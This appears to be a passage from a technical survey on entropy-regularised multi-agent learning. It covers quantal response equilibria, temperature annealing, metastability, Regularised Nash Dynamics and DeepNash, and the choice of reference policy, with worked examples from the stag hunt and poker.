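The result also depends on how the designer divides the choices into actions. Suppose the stag hunt program offers four equivalent ways to hunt stag and one way to hunt hare. A uniform policy then chooses stag 80% of the time, which makes stag worth 3.2 and hare 3, so learning from uniform play leads to stag at every temperature. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) discusses this kind of sensitivity and compares the main branch of a coordination game when there is one outside option and when there are two. Merging or splitting equivalent actions changes both the starting policy and the entropy bonus.

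### A long plateau need not be an equilibrium

The examples so far have assumed that learning settles at a QRE, but a run can also stay almost unchanged for a long time without being at one. Such a state is called metastable. This happens in the stag hunt just above its critical temperature. At τ = 0.28, the stag equilibrium no longer exists, but the forces on the agents nearly cancel where it used to be. Agents that start by almost always choosing stag spend roughly 150 time units near a stag probability of 0.92 before they move to hare. At τ = 0.5, the stag probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75 in only 2.3 time units.

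Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found another source of metastability in a standard algorithm at constant temperature. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a value estimate for each action and updates only the estimate of the action it just took. They trained two such agents, with softmax policies, on a standard prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a higher reward. In some settings, the agents cooperated for so long that cooperation looked stable, but the paper's model shows that it was a transient phase, which an opponent could exploit. With a higher discount factor, the agents kept oscillating.

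The finding also limits what the theory of jumps can predict. The smooth equations that Leonardos and Piliouras use assume in effect that agents update all their action values at a similar rate. In ordinary Q-learning, however, estimates for rarely chosen actions go out of date. Goll and colleagues point out that the smooth equations describe variants of Q-learning that correct for this or collect large batches of experience between updates. One such model matched real runs with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not runs with much smaller batches.

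A game with a single Nash equilibrium can also have several QREs, so having only one equilibrium in the original game does not rule out jumps during annealing. In *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, Harris, McCallum and Harré report several QREs for games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They also prove that with two agents and two actions, equilibria can appear or vanish only in two types of pattern, called folds and cusps.

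If noise never stops, a population may eventually leave even a stable equilibrium. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows where such a population spends most of its time in symmetric two-action games with large populations. If one equilibrium is both more efficient and safer, noisy learning selects it whatever the agents' attitude to risk, but if one is more efficient and the other safer, the selection can depend on that attitude. These are long-run results, and a training run may end well before they apply.

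### Starting points in larger games

*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) studies random games with many actions and positively correlated payoffs. Learning converged to the same equilibrium from every start above a critical temperature, but depended on the initial policies below it. The critical temperature rises with the number of agents and with the alignment of their payoffs. For many agents with identical payoffs, it is roughly twice as high as in a zero-sum game with the same number of agents. A temperature high enough to make the result independent of the initial policies in a competitive task may therefore be too low in a cooperative one. The paper derives these thresholds from an approximation for very large action sets and compares the approximation with simulations.

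In mean-field games, the equilibrium reached can also depend on the initialisation when a contraction guarantee, such as that of Akbaş and colleagues, does not apply. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives an example with at least three equilibria, where different initialisations lead to different equilibria.

Agents in the same population can also start with different policies. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* that these differences disappear over time under a learning rule that applies the softmax to past regrets. In zero-sum and potential games, the agents converge to QREs. Their simulations suggested that the initial diversity may influence which QRE the population reaches when a game has several, but they did not prove this.

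Some convergence proofs for learning agents do not show which equilibrium the agents will reach. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) let each agent respond to the average action of its neighbours. Their proof assumes that the temperature falls to zero and that the equilibrium at every stage is either the global optimum or a saddle point. Both equilibria of the stag hunt meet the second condition. "Stag, stag" is the global optimum, and "hare, hare" is a saddle point because neither agent gains by deviating alone and neither loses if the other deviates. The proof therefore allows agents to settle at the worse equilibrium. Yang, Luo and colleagues found that learning could converge even without the second condition, but convergence alone does not show that the agents reached a good equilibrium.

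Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the Ising model, in which neighbouring magnets tend to point the same way and this order disappears above a critical temperature. Their result is one of the closest matches in trained agents to the transitions described here. But each magnet has only two directions, and in the two-action calculation above there is no range of temperatures in which random play and coordination are both stable.

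The evidence for the trap at uniform play is mostly theoretical. The disconnected branches, the possibility of unbounded gains or losses, and the switch between technologies are theorems about idealised learners. The thresholds for the ten-way game and the stag hunt are calculations. The experiments of Leonardos and Piliouras, Hu and colleagues, and Goll and colleagues used small games without deep neural networks, so they do not show how often the trap occurs in deep learning. A deep network may respond differently because it shares parameters across situations, so an update in one situation can change the policy in another.

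### Ways out and their limits

One remedy is to start training from a policy that already favours the desired equilibrium, for example by first imitating demonstrations. This starting policy must give one action a probability above about 24% in the ten-way game at τ = 0.15, and must give stag a probability above 78% in the stag hunt at τ = 0.1. The temperature also has to be low enough for the desired equilibrium to exist. In the stag hunt at τ = 0.5, even agents that start with a 99% probability of choosing stag end up choosing hare. The designer must also know in advance which equilibrium is desirable, although training is often meant to discover this.

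Varied starts require less knowledge, because the designer only has to train several groups from different initial policies and keep the one with the highest task payoff. If both agents in a group start with the same probability of playing stag, and that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across groups, about 22% of groups reach the stag equilibrium at τ = 0.1. The variation must be between groups. If each of a thousand agents in the ten-way game starts with its own random preference, the preferences largely cancel and the population is still close to uniform. Random starts may also rarely come near a good equilibrium when there are many actions or the task is long.

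A temperature pulse is most useful when agents have already settled on a poor equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras tested one in a potential game with two agents and ten actions each, using 100 starting points, one near each pair of actions. Before the pulse, the runs had reached different local optima. At its peak, the agents in every run played nearly uniformly, and as the temperature fell, every run reached the same optimum, which was the best one in this game. After a pulse, the outcome therefore depends on the main branch instead of the starting point. This helps if the branch leads to a good equilibrium, but does harm in games like the stag hunt, where it doesn't. In the symmetric ten-way game, a pulse that ends at τ = 0.15 would leave the population at uniform play, even if it had been coordinated before.

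Faster annealing helps if the agents would otherwise move away from a good starting strategy or spend too long at uniform play. Agents that begin with a 90% probability of choosing stag at τ = 0.5 will still reach the stag equilibrium if the temperature drops to zero within about 2.3 time units. After that, their probability of choosing stag is so low that learning leads to hare. Agents that begin at uniform play reach hare however fast the temperature drops.

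A fast drop also makes the result depend more on chance. Suppose one of the ten actions has a payoff 10% higher than the others. If the temperature starts above τ = 0.24, where there is only one equilibrium, and is annealed slowly, the population ends up at this action. If the temperature is zero from the start, another action can take over if its initial share is more than 10% larger than the better action's, for example 11.5% instead of 10%. The random initialisation of a network can easily produce a difference of that size.

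## Choosing between speed and faithfulness: fixed, falling and re-centred regularisation

A high temperature makes learning settle quickly, but at an equilibrium that may be far from the intended one. A low temperature reduces this distance but slows learning in roughly the same proportion. A designer can compromise on a small fixed temperature, lower the temperature during training, or keep it fixed and move the reference policy. In two-player zero-sum games, moving the reference policy can lead to an exact Nash equilibrium without lowering the temperature.

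### Why a higher temperature speeds up learning

In the original game, an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own policy, so its best response can flip when the opponent changes only a little. The entropy bonus makes the payoff curve downwards around a single best policy. Against fixed opponents, an agent with policy π falls short of its best regularised payoff by exactly τ D(π, π′), where π′ is its softmax response and

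D(π, π′) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a))

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. The divergence is at least half the square of the total difference in probabilities, so the loss grows at least quadratically with the distance from π′. This property is called strong concavity, and its strength is proportional to τ.

*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* turns the curvature into a convergence rate for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose each agent could respond to the policy that its opponent is about to adopt:

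new π(a) ∝ (old π(a))^(1 − ητ) × exp(η Q_next(a))

where η is the step size and Q_next(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's next policy. Each update would multiply the agents' total divergence from the QRE by at most 1 − ητ. Real agents cannot know the opponent's next policy, but they can predict it. Each agent computes a provisional policy from the current payoffs, then repeats the update from its old policy, using the payoffs against the opponent's provisional one. This achieves the same rate if η is at most 1/(τ + 2M), where M is the largest payoff in absolute terms. Starting from uniform play, the divergence falls below δ within

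(1/(ητ)) × log((log|A₁| + log|A₂|)/δ)

updates. The table applies the formula to payoffs between −1 and 1, ten actions per agent and δ = 0.01.

| τ | Updates that suffice | Bound on the sum of gains at the QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 130 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1,230 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 12,300 | 0.0046 |

Giving each agent a thousand actions would increase the number of updates by only 18%. If the agents have different temperatures, the lower temperature determines the rate.

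The prediction step is worth the extra computation at low temperatures. Sokota and colleagues showed that regularised learning can converge at a linear rate without it, but only with smaller steps. In the lopsided game from the background section, agents who update at the same time without predicting converge only if η is below about 1.4τ, according to a calculation near the equilibrium. At τ = 0.01, they need about 14,400 updates to shrink the divergence by a factor of e, even with the best step size. With prediction, 400 are enough, although each update evaluates the payoffs twice.

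In tasks with many steps, the payoffs that agents learn from keep changing because they include the value of later situations. Cen and colleagues therefore update the value estimates more slowly than the policies. Convergence is again linear, but the number of updates grows in proportion to |S|/((1−γ)⁴τ), ignoring logarithms, where |S| is the number of situations. The constants are also very large. With 100 situations and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows a step size of at most 3 × 10⁻¹³, so it supports the general trade-off but gives no realistic training time. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, the step size can be as large as 1/(8H), regardless of the number of situations.

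Situations that rarely occur also slow learning down. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) study continuous-time learning in games with hidden information. For two-player zero-sum games, they prove that the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ζτt), where ζ is a lower bound on the probability that the opponent's moves and chance allow any given situation to arise. If they allow some situation only once in a thousand games, the guaranteed rate is at least a thousand times lower than in a one-shot game.

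### The much weaker guarantee for general games

Sun and colleagues guarantee linear convergence in any one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1 if the temperature τ is more than twice the total number of actions across all agents. With two agents and ten actions each, the guarantee requires τ above 40. At τ = 40, an agent's best action is at most 1.025 times as probable as its worst, so the equilibrium is almost uniform whatever the payoffs are.

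A sharper estimate removes the number of actions from this condition. If another agent's log-probabilities change by at most x, its probabilities change by at most x in total, which changes any expected payoff by at most x/2. The bonus outweighs these effects if τ exceeds (N−1)/2 for N agents, which is 0.5 for two. No lower threshold can guarantee convergence to a single QRE in every two-agent game, because two agents who earn 1 when they choose the same one of two actions have several QREs below τ = 0.5, as the previous section showed.

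Even τ = 0.5 is too high to give a useful guarantee of accuracy. With ten actions, the error bound τ log n is 1.15, more than the whole range of payoffs. To combine fast convergence with a small error, a designer therefore has to rely on the structure of the game, such as zero-sum payoffs.

### A budget for the temperature

The bias bound from the section on fixed temperatures allows a designer to work backwards from an acceptable error. For a total error of 0.01 and ten actions per agent, the condition of Cen and colleagues gives

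τ ≤ 0.01 / (2 × 4.61) ≈ 0.001

in a one-shot game and τ ≤ 0.00001 at γ = 0.99. The second figure is so low partly because, with payoffs of up to 1 per step, an error of 0.01 is only a ten-thousandth of the largest possible return.

Setting τ in proportion to the error ε also determines the training time. In a one-shot game, the number of updates grows like M/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times more updates. In the discounted case, it grows like |S|/((1−γ)⁵ε), so moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the guaranteed bound on training time by 100,000.

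Experiments have used coefficients 50 to 200 times the one-shot budget. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck, Perolat and colleagues obtained their best result with a final temperature of 0.05, and they cite earlier work that used 0.1. The Stratego program DeepNash used 0.2.

Such values can work partly because the budget covers the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller, as in the lopsided game. The experiments also had less ambitious targets. The best Leduc result had a NashConv (the sum of both agents' possible gains) of 0.10, ten times the error assumed above. The scale of the payoffs matters too. At very low temperatures, noise in the value estimates can add more error than the reduction in bias removes, as in the mean-field bound of Yardim and He. DeepNash's temperature does not limit its final accuracy, because DeepNash moves its reference policy.

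### One update rule with three settings

Magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced, includes the reference policy ρ explicitly:

new π(a) ∝ [ π(a) × ρ(a)^(ητ) × exp(η Q(a)) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

The old policy has an exponent of 1/(1+ητ) and the reference policy ρ has an exponent of ητ/(1+ητ). With a uniform ρ and a constant τ, the update stops at an ordinary QRE. Annealing lowers τ and leaves ρ uniform. Re-centring keeps τ constant and periodically replaces ρ with the current policy.

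### A small fixed temperature

A fixed temperature is the simplest choice, and the theory of its final error is the most complete. The designer sets the temperature by computing the budget, or by solving a small version of the game to find a less conservative value. The designer then chooses a step size small enough for this temperature and trains until the policies stop changing.

Learners typically fail by cycling. In the lopsided game with η = 0.1 and no prediction step, the QRE is stable only above τ = 0.072. At lower temperatures the QRE is more accurate, but the agents spiral away from it and keep orbiting. The designer will see the probabilities rise and fall in a regular pattern, while exploitability stops falling or rises again. A smaller step, a prediction step or a higher temperature helps, but a longer run does not.

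*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) reports this failure in small games with exact payoffs. Magnetic mirror descent with a weak, fixed uniform reference failed to reach the required accuracy in four of six games. The other two games are poor evidence that the method works, because uniform play was already an equilibrium and even an unregularised learner stayed there. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, exploitability rose sharply once the strength of the pull fell below about 0.2. Leal attributes the cycling to insufficient regularisation. By the calculation above, a smaller step should also have restored convergence without a change in temperature.

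If the opponent may not follow the same algorithm, τ can also be chosen from the length of the run. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* considers one agent that faces arbitrary opponents for T rounds. With τ proportional to √(log T/T) and a falling step size, the agent's total shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero as T grows. An earlier version of this method, without the entropy bonus, had to mix in some uniform play to obtain such a guarantee.

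### Lowering the temperature during training

With annealing, agents learn quickly at first and end with less bias. A simple schedule trains the agents until they have nearly settled, halves τ, and repeats. Each stage starts close to its target because neighbouring temperatures usually have similar QREs. The time per stage roughly doubles as τ halves, so the last stage takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. Annealing therefore avoids the slow initial approach at a low temperature, but the training time is still inversely proportional to the final temperature.

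If the temperature τ falls too fast, some of the agents' error is never corrected. Near a zero-sum equilibrium, in continuous time, regularisation with a constant τ shrinks an error by a factor of e^(−τt). When τ changes, the sum of τ over time replaces τt. If τ starts at 0.1 and halves every 10 time units, this sum never exceeds 1.44, so an initial error shrinks by a factor of at most 4.2 however long the run continues. If τ falls in proportion to 1/t, the sum grows without limit and the error keeps shrinking towards zero.

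Designers often stop lowering the temperature τ while it is still positive. Perolat and colleagues lowered τ exponentially from 1 to one of six targets between 1 and 0 while training a neural network on Leduc poker. The target of 0.05 gave a NashConv of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play, an older method, and at least 0.2 for other algorithms in a standard software library. They warn that training might diverge at low targets. Their warning fits both calculations, since a low τ weakens the correction of errors and reduces the largest step at which the QRE is stable.

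Exploitability that falls and then rises indicates that τ has become too small for the step size. The designer can return to the last good checkpoint and either continue with smaller steps or stop there. In games with several equilibria, a sudden change in the task payoff may instead mean the agents have jumped to a different equilibrium, which smaller steps will not correct.

### Moving the reference instead

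Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind DeepNash, changes the reference and leaves the temperature alone. It starts with an arbitrary reference that gives every action some probability. The payoff of each agent is then

r − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + τ log(π_opp(b)/ρ_opp(b))

where b is the opponent's action. An agent pays for choosing actions more often than its reference does, and gains when its opponent does so. The agents train until they settle at the equilibrium of this modified game. Their policies then become the new references, and training continues from there.

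As with prior descent in mean-field games, a reference that has stopped changing is an equilibrium of the original game. It remains to show that the policies approach such a point. At the end of a round, the softmax rule gives π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). Let π₁\* and π₂\* be Nash policies of a one-shot zero-sum game, and add the divergences of both agents. Taking logarithms and averaging over π\* and over π gives

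D(π\*, ρ) − D(π\*, π) = D(π, ρ) + (1/τ) [ J(π₁\*, π₂) − J(π₁, π₂\*) ].

The first agent's Nash policy guarantees it at least the value of the game, and the second agent's Nash policy limits the first to at most that value, so the term in square brackets cannot be negative. Each round therefore brings the agents closer to equilibrium by at least the divergence between their old and new policies. Since the sum of these divergences is finite, the policy changes must shrink to zero.

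Perolat and colleagues extend the result to sequential games with hidden information, but their proof of convergence requires every action to have positive probability in every Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that convergence also holds without this condition. Leal's results support the conjecture in Kuhn poker, which the proof excludes because equilibrium play never folds the best card. Learning with a moving reference reached a NashConv of zero in this game.

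A constant temperature of τ = 1 is enough in the lopsided game. The table shows the results at the end of successive rounds, starting from a uniform reference.

| Round | Row plays A | Column plays A | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.009 |

The policies spiral towards (0.4, 0.4), and each round removes about 36% of the remaining distance. A fixed uniform reference would need τ = 0.026 to be as accurate as round 8. If each round and the single run at τ = 0.026 last long enough to shrink their own errors a hundredfold, the eight rounds take about 37 time units in total and the single run takes about 175.

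A higher τ shortens each round but requires more rounds, because the agents stay closer to the old reference. In the same game, one round removes 84% of the distance at τ = 0.2 and only 3% at τ = 5. The temperature therefore affects the training time but not the equilibrium the agents eventually reach, at least when the game has only one. If several equilibria have equal value, the initial reference helps determine which one the agents reach.

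### How often to reset the reference

The reset interval determines how close the agents come to the modified game's equilibrium before that game changes. In the extreme case of a reset after every update, ρ equals π and the update rule becomes

new π(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(η Q(a)/(1+ητ)).

Resetting the reference policy at every step gives the unregularised multiplicative-weights rule with a slightly smaller step, and the agents cycle as if there were no bonus. If the interval between resets is too long, the agents spend most of their time at an equilibrium they have already found, and exploitability falls in steps separated by long flat stretches. If exploitability oscillates within each interval, the agents are not settling, and raising the temperature or reducing the step size works better than resetting more often.

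An abrupt reset also causes a sudden change in the payoffs. In neural-network runs on Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues changed the reference every 75,000 steps and blended the old and new payoffs during the first half of each interval. Training converged even at very high temperatures, so the method was less sensitive to τ than annealing was.

The right step size still depends on the size of the payoffs. Leal ran Regularised Nash Dynamics on 180 random games. With a step size of 1, it cycled in about half of them, but it converged in all of them after Leal divided the step by each game's payoff range. These games are small enough for exact calculation, so they test the learning rule without the errors of a neural network.

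*Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (Zhang, 2020) describes an early variant that resets the reference to a separately computed Nash policy. Computing that policy requires solving a linear program, which is slow, while the softmax response has a simple formula. So the algorithm uses softmax policies for most updates and computes the Nash policy only occasionally, on a schedule that adapts during training. In pursuit games, a soccer game and a sequential version of rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm was about ten times faster than existing methods.

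### DeepNash and Stratego

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. The game has about 10^535 possible states, and each player can choose from about 10^66 starting arrangements. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash entirely through self-play, and it does not search ahead during play.

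Training kept the temperature τ at 0.2 and reset the reference policy every 10,000 steps at first, then at intervals of up to 100,000 steps. At this temperature, a plain entropy bonus could have outweighed the reward for winning. If a win is worth 1 and a player makes 200 choices among ten options each, the bonus can total as much as 92 (0.2 × 200 × ln 10). With a moving reference, the penalty instead shrinks as the policy and the reference converge.

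In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the online platform Gravon and placed third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also beat eight existing Stratego programs, with a win rate of over 97%. These results show that the method works at scale, but they don't measure the distance from a Nash equilibrium. Measuring exploitability requires a best response to the trained policy, and computing one is infeasible in Stratego.

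DeepNash also needed a correction for the small probabilities that the softmax leaves on bad moves. An opponent could make safe waiting moves until DeepNash played one. A blunder with a probability of 0.1% per move has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 moves. In the last phase of training, Perolat and colleagues therefore removed actions with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/32. Further rules filtered out obvious mistakes during play. The match results come from this whole system, not from Regularised Nash Dynamics alone.

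### Convergence without a bonus

Some learning rules converge in zero-sum games without any regularisation. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, adapt Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, to learning agents. The probability of each action changes at the rate

[Q(a) − J]₊ − π(a) Σ [Q(b) − J]₊

where J is the agent's current average payoff and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. Actions that do better than average gain probability, even if the agent hardly uses them at present, and all actions give up probability in proportion to their share. The rule has neither a temperature nor a reference, so nothing displaces the equilibrium.

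Greater accuracy still takes longer to reach without the bonus. When there is no noise, Zhang and Stella's equations imply that the largest possible gain falls at least as fast as 1/t. The time needed to reach an error of ε is then proportional to 1/ε, much like the guarantee for a regularised method with a budgeted temperature. With noisy payoffs, the error stops falling at a level that depends on the noise.

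The experiments used variants of rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. With constant payoffs, the unregularised method usually reached low exploitability sooner, but the regularised baselines sometimes ended with a lower NashConv. In the two poker games, both methods converged steadily.

The difference was clearer when payoffs changed during training. In rock-paper-scissors, the most valuable match-up rotated every 1,250 or 2,500 steps, and no combination of temperature and reset interval worked well in every test. When Zhang and Stella changed the bet size in Kuhn poker, Regularised Nash Dynamics oscillated and the unregularised method had a lower NashConv, although neither fully kept up with the change. A reference learned under the old payoffs pulls agents towards a policy that does not suit the new game. This is a good reason to avoid a slowly moving reference if the rules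 may change, but not in a game with fixed rules, such as Stratego.

### The case for aiming at a shifted equilibrium

The discussion so far has treated the displacement as an error, but Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025) argue in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* that outside zero-sum games a Nash equilibrium is often the wrong target. Finding one is computationally intractable in general, and a game may have many. An ordinary QRE does not solve these problems, because the temperature needed to compute it reliably depends on the payoffs and the number of actions, as in the theorem of Sun and colleagues.

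They propose the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which adds caution about the other agents' behaviour to the entropy bonus. Each agent evaluates its policy as if an imaginary adversary could alter the others' play, at a price. It maximises

min over p of [ expected payoff against p + (1/κ) × penalty(p, π_others) ] + τH(π)

where p is the adversary's choice for the other agents, the penalty grows as p moves away from their actual policies, and κ measures risk aversion. As κ approaches zero, altering their play becomes prohibitively expensive and the ordinary QRE returns. As κ grows, the agent prepares for the worst case.

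Mazumdar and colleagues prove that agents that are sufficiently risk-averse and random can compute such an equilibrium efficiently in any game with finitely many agents and actions, and in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The required levels do not depend on the payoffs. Each agent's payoffs now conflict with those of its own imaginary adversary, which makes the problem similar to a zero-sum game. Neither risk aversion nor randomness would be enough alone. The parameters that reproduce average human play in 13 two-player games fall within the range where computation is efficient.

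In the stag hunt from the previous section, where stag pays 4 or 0 and hare always pays 3, risk aversion can change the outcome considerably. Leave out the entropy bonus and let the penalty be the KL divergence. An agent then values stag at

−(1/κ) log(x exp(−4κ) + 1 − x)

where x is the probability that the partner chooses stag. A risk-neutral agent prefers stag when x exceeds 0.75. At κ = 1, x must exceed 0.968. Against a partner who chooses stag 90% of the time, stag has an average payoff of 3.6, but the cautious agent values it at only 2.15 and hunts hare.

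In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) add that a small error in an estimated payoff can flip an exact best response but changes a softmax response only slightly. They prove that under their conditions the whole risk-averse equilibrium changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, whereas a Nash equilibrium can jump. On coordination benchmarks, their agents performed competitively when paired with the partners they had trained with. When paired with partners from other training runs, they were substantially more robust than agents trained with Nash-based methods.

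The risk-averse equilibrium that Gonzales and colleagues describe as unique cannot be unique for all values of κ and τ. As both approach zero, the game reverts to the original, which can have several equilibria. Their bound on losses during learning also weakens as τ rises, because the entropy bonus widens the range of possible returns from H to H(1 + τ log n).

Whether the displacement is an error therefore depends on what a Nash policy would offer. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, and moving away from it can weaken that guarantee. In the stag hunt, an agent that follows the better Nash equilibrium by hunting stag earns nothing if its partner chooses hare. The cautious policy protects the agent when its partner is unfamiliar, but gives up the extra payoff that two agents could earn by both hunting stag.

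## Choosing the reference policy

A plain entropy bonus pulls every agent towards the uniform policy, but a designer can use any other policy as the reference instead. The choice of reference affects how far the equilibrium moves and, when a game has several equilibria, which one the agents reach.

### From entropy to relative entropy

As the section on entropy objectives explained, an entropy bonus differs only by a constant from a penalty for distance from the uniform policy u:

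H(π) = log n − D(π, u)

where n is the number of actions and D is the KL divergence, also known as relative entropy. With a general reference ρ, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ D(π, ρ), which gives π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ).

An agent with a KL penalty of weight τ towards a reference policy ρ chooses the same policy as it would with a plain entropy bonus if τ log ρ(a) were added to the payoff of each action a. If the reference makes action A ten times as likely as action B, B's payoff has to be 2.30τ higher than A's for the agent to play both equally often. The agent never plays an action to which the reference gives zero probability, however high its payoff.

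The error bound for a fixed temperature changes accordingly. Let a be an agent's best action against the others at a regularised equilibrium. Always playing a would cost the agent a penalty of τ log(1/ρ(a)), and its actual policy does at least as well in the regularised game. In the original game it can therefore gain at most

τ log(1/ρ(a)).

A uniform reference gives the usual bound of τ log n, which is 6.9τ for a thousand actions. The bound falls to 0.7τ if the reference plays the best action half the time, and rises to 13.8τ if it plays that action once in a million times.

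### Duplicated actions

The uniform reference may look neutral, but it depends on how the programmer lists the actions. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and the program contains b interchangeable copies of B. A uniform policy then plays B with a total probability of b/(1 + b), which is 80% for four copies and 90% for nine. At a positive temperature, the ratio of the total probability of B to that of A is

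b × exp((Q(B) − Q(A))/τ),

so the copies have the same effect as an extra payoff of τ log b for B. With nine copies and τ = 0.1, B can pay 0.22 less than A and still be equally likely.

This extra payoff vanishes as the temperature falls to zero, but it can still affect which equilibrium is selected. The main branch of equilibria starts at the reference policy, so the copies shift its starting point and may change which equilibrium it leads to, as with the four ways of hunting stag in the section on random starts.

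Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a measure of randomness that takes copies into account, which they call affinity entropy. It requires a table K of similarities between actions, with values from 0 for unrelated actions to 1 for copies. The definition is

H_a(π) = (1/p) [ 1 − Σ_a ( Σ_a′ K(a, a′) π(a′)/k(a′) )^(p+1) ]

where p is a parameter above 0 and at most 1, and k(a′) is the (p+1)-norm of the column of K that belongs to a′. For p = 1, this is the square root of the column's sum of squares.

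In the example with b copies of B, take p = 1 and treat A and B as unrelated. Then k is 1 for A and √b for each copy of B. If P is the total probability of B, the inner sum is 1 − P for A and P/√b for each copy. Squaring and adding these terms gives

H_a = 1 − (1 − P)² − P².

The expression no longer depends on the number of copies, and its maximum is at P = ½. Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary KL penalty and take as their reference a policy that maximises affinity entropy. In this example, the reference plays A half the time and divides the other half among the copies of B, which removes the factor b from the ratio above.

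The researchers tested the method on ratings of language models. In their game, one player picks a prompt and two others each pick a model to answer it. They started with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added redundant prompts on which the top-rated model did badly. Adding 250 such prompts pushed that model well down the ranking under Elo, a rating system based on average results. With the affinity-based reference, the model stayed first even after 500 were added. An equilibrium selected with ordinary entropy did not give stable rankings. These experiments computed equilibria directly, so they don't show how the method works with agents that learn by trial and error.

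The designer still has to decide what counts as similar. Liu and colleagues compare two actions by the average squared difference in the agent's payoff when everyone else acts at random, and a width parameter σ determines how quickly similarity falls as this difference grows. Exact copies are safe under this rule, but Liu and colleagues offer no guarantee for near copies. The rule also treats two actions as copies if they always give the agent the same payoff, even if one harms another agent.

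*Deviation Ratings* (2025) does not use entropy. Its algorithm searches for the equilibrium at which agents would lose the most by deviating. It minimises the largest gain from any deviation, fixes the deviations that limit this minimum, and repeats this for the rest. Adding a copy of an action does not change the largest gain, so copies do not affect the result.

### Zero-sum games with many equilibria

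In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria have the same value, but the strategies can be very different. One of the test games in Leal's *Which Nash Equilibrium?* adds a third action, Safe, to matching pennies. Safe always gives a payoff of 0, which is also the value of the game. Row can play Safe with any probability from 0 to 1 and remain at a Nash equilibrium, as long as it divides the remaining probability evenly between the other two actions.

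A uniform reference selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy, in which Row plays Safe one third of the time. If the game contains a second copy of Safe, Row plays the two copies half of the time in total. Both results are exact equilibria of the original game, so lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of the copy. Leal cites earlier work that favoured the maximum-entropy equilibrium because duplicating strategies does not change it, but in this pair of games only the value stays the same.

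Suppose the reference is fixed and the game is one-shot and zero-sum. Replacing H with −D in the earlier argument about combined entropy shows that the regularised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as any Nash equilibrium is. As τ falls to zero, the agents therefore approach the Nash equilibrium with the smallest total divergence from the reference. This equilibrium is called the information projection of the reference, and for a uniform reference it is the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

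Leal conjectures that Regularised Nash Dynamics selects the same equilibrium, although it keeps τ constant and moves the reference. The study compared Regularised Nash Dynamics with CFR+, an older method that favours actions that would have earned more if played more often, and that uses the average of its past policies. For each game, the table gives a probability that differs between the game's equilibria, such as how often the first player in Kuhn poker bluffs by betting with the lowest card.

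| Game | Maximum-entropy equilibrium | Regularised Nash Dynamics | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with Safe | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The same with two copies of Safe | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Matching pennies with a duplicated action | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Lopsided pennies with a safe action | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 |
| A game with a two-dimensional set of equilibria | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 |
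| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 |

The 180 random games from the previous section are lopsided versions of matching pennies with one to three safe actions. Regularised Nash Dynamics and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. Regularised Nash Dynamics reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94% of them. Longer training did not close the difference. In the lopsided game from the table, CFR+ moved slightly further from the maximum-entropy point between 2,000 and 200,000 iterations. Leal could not explain this drift, but ruled out a common explanation that the rule of ignoring actions with negative regret causes it.

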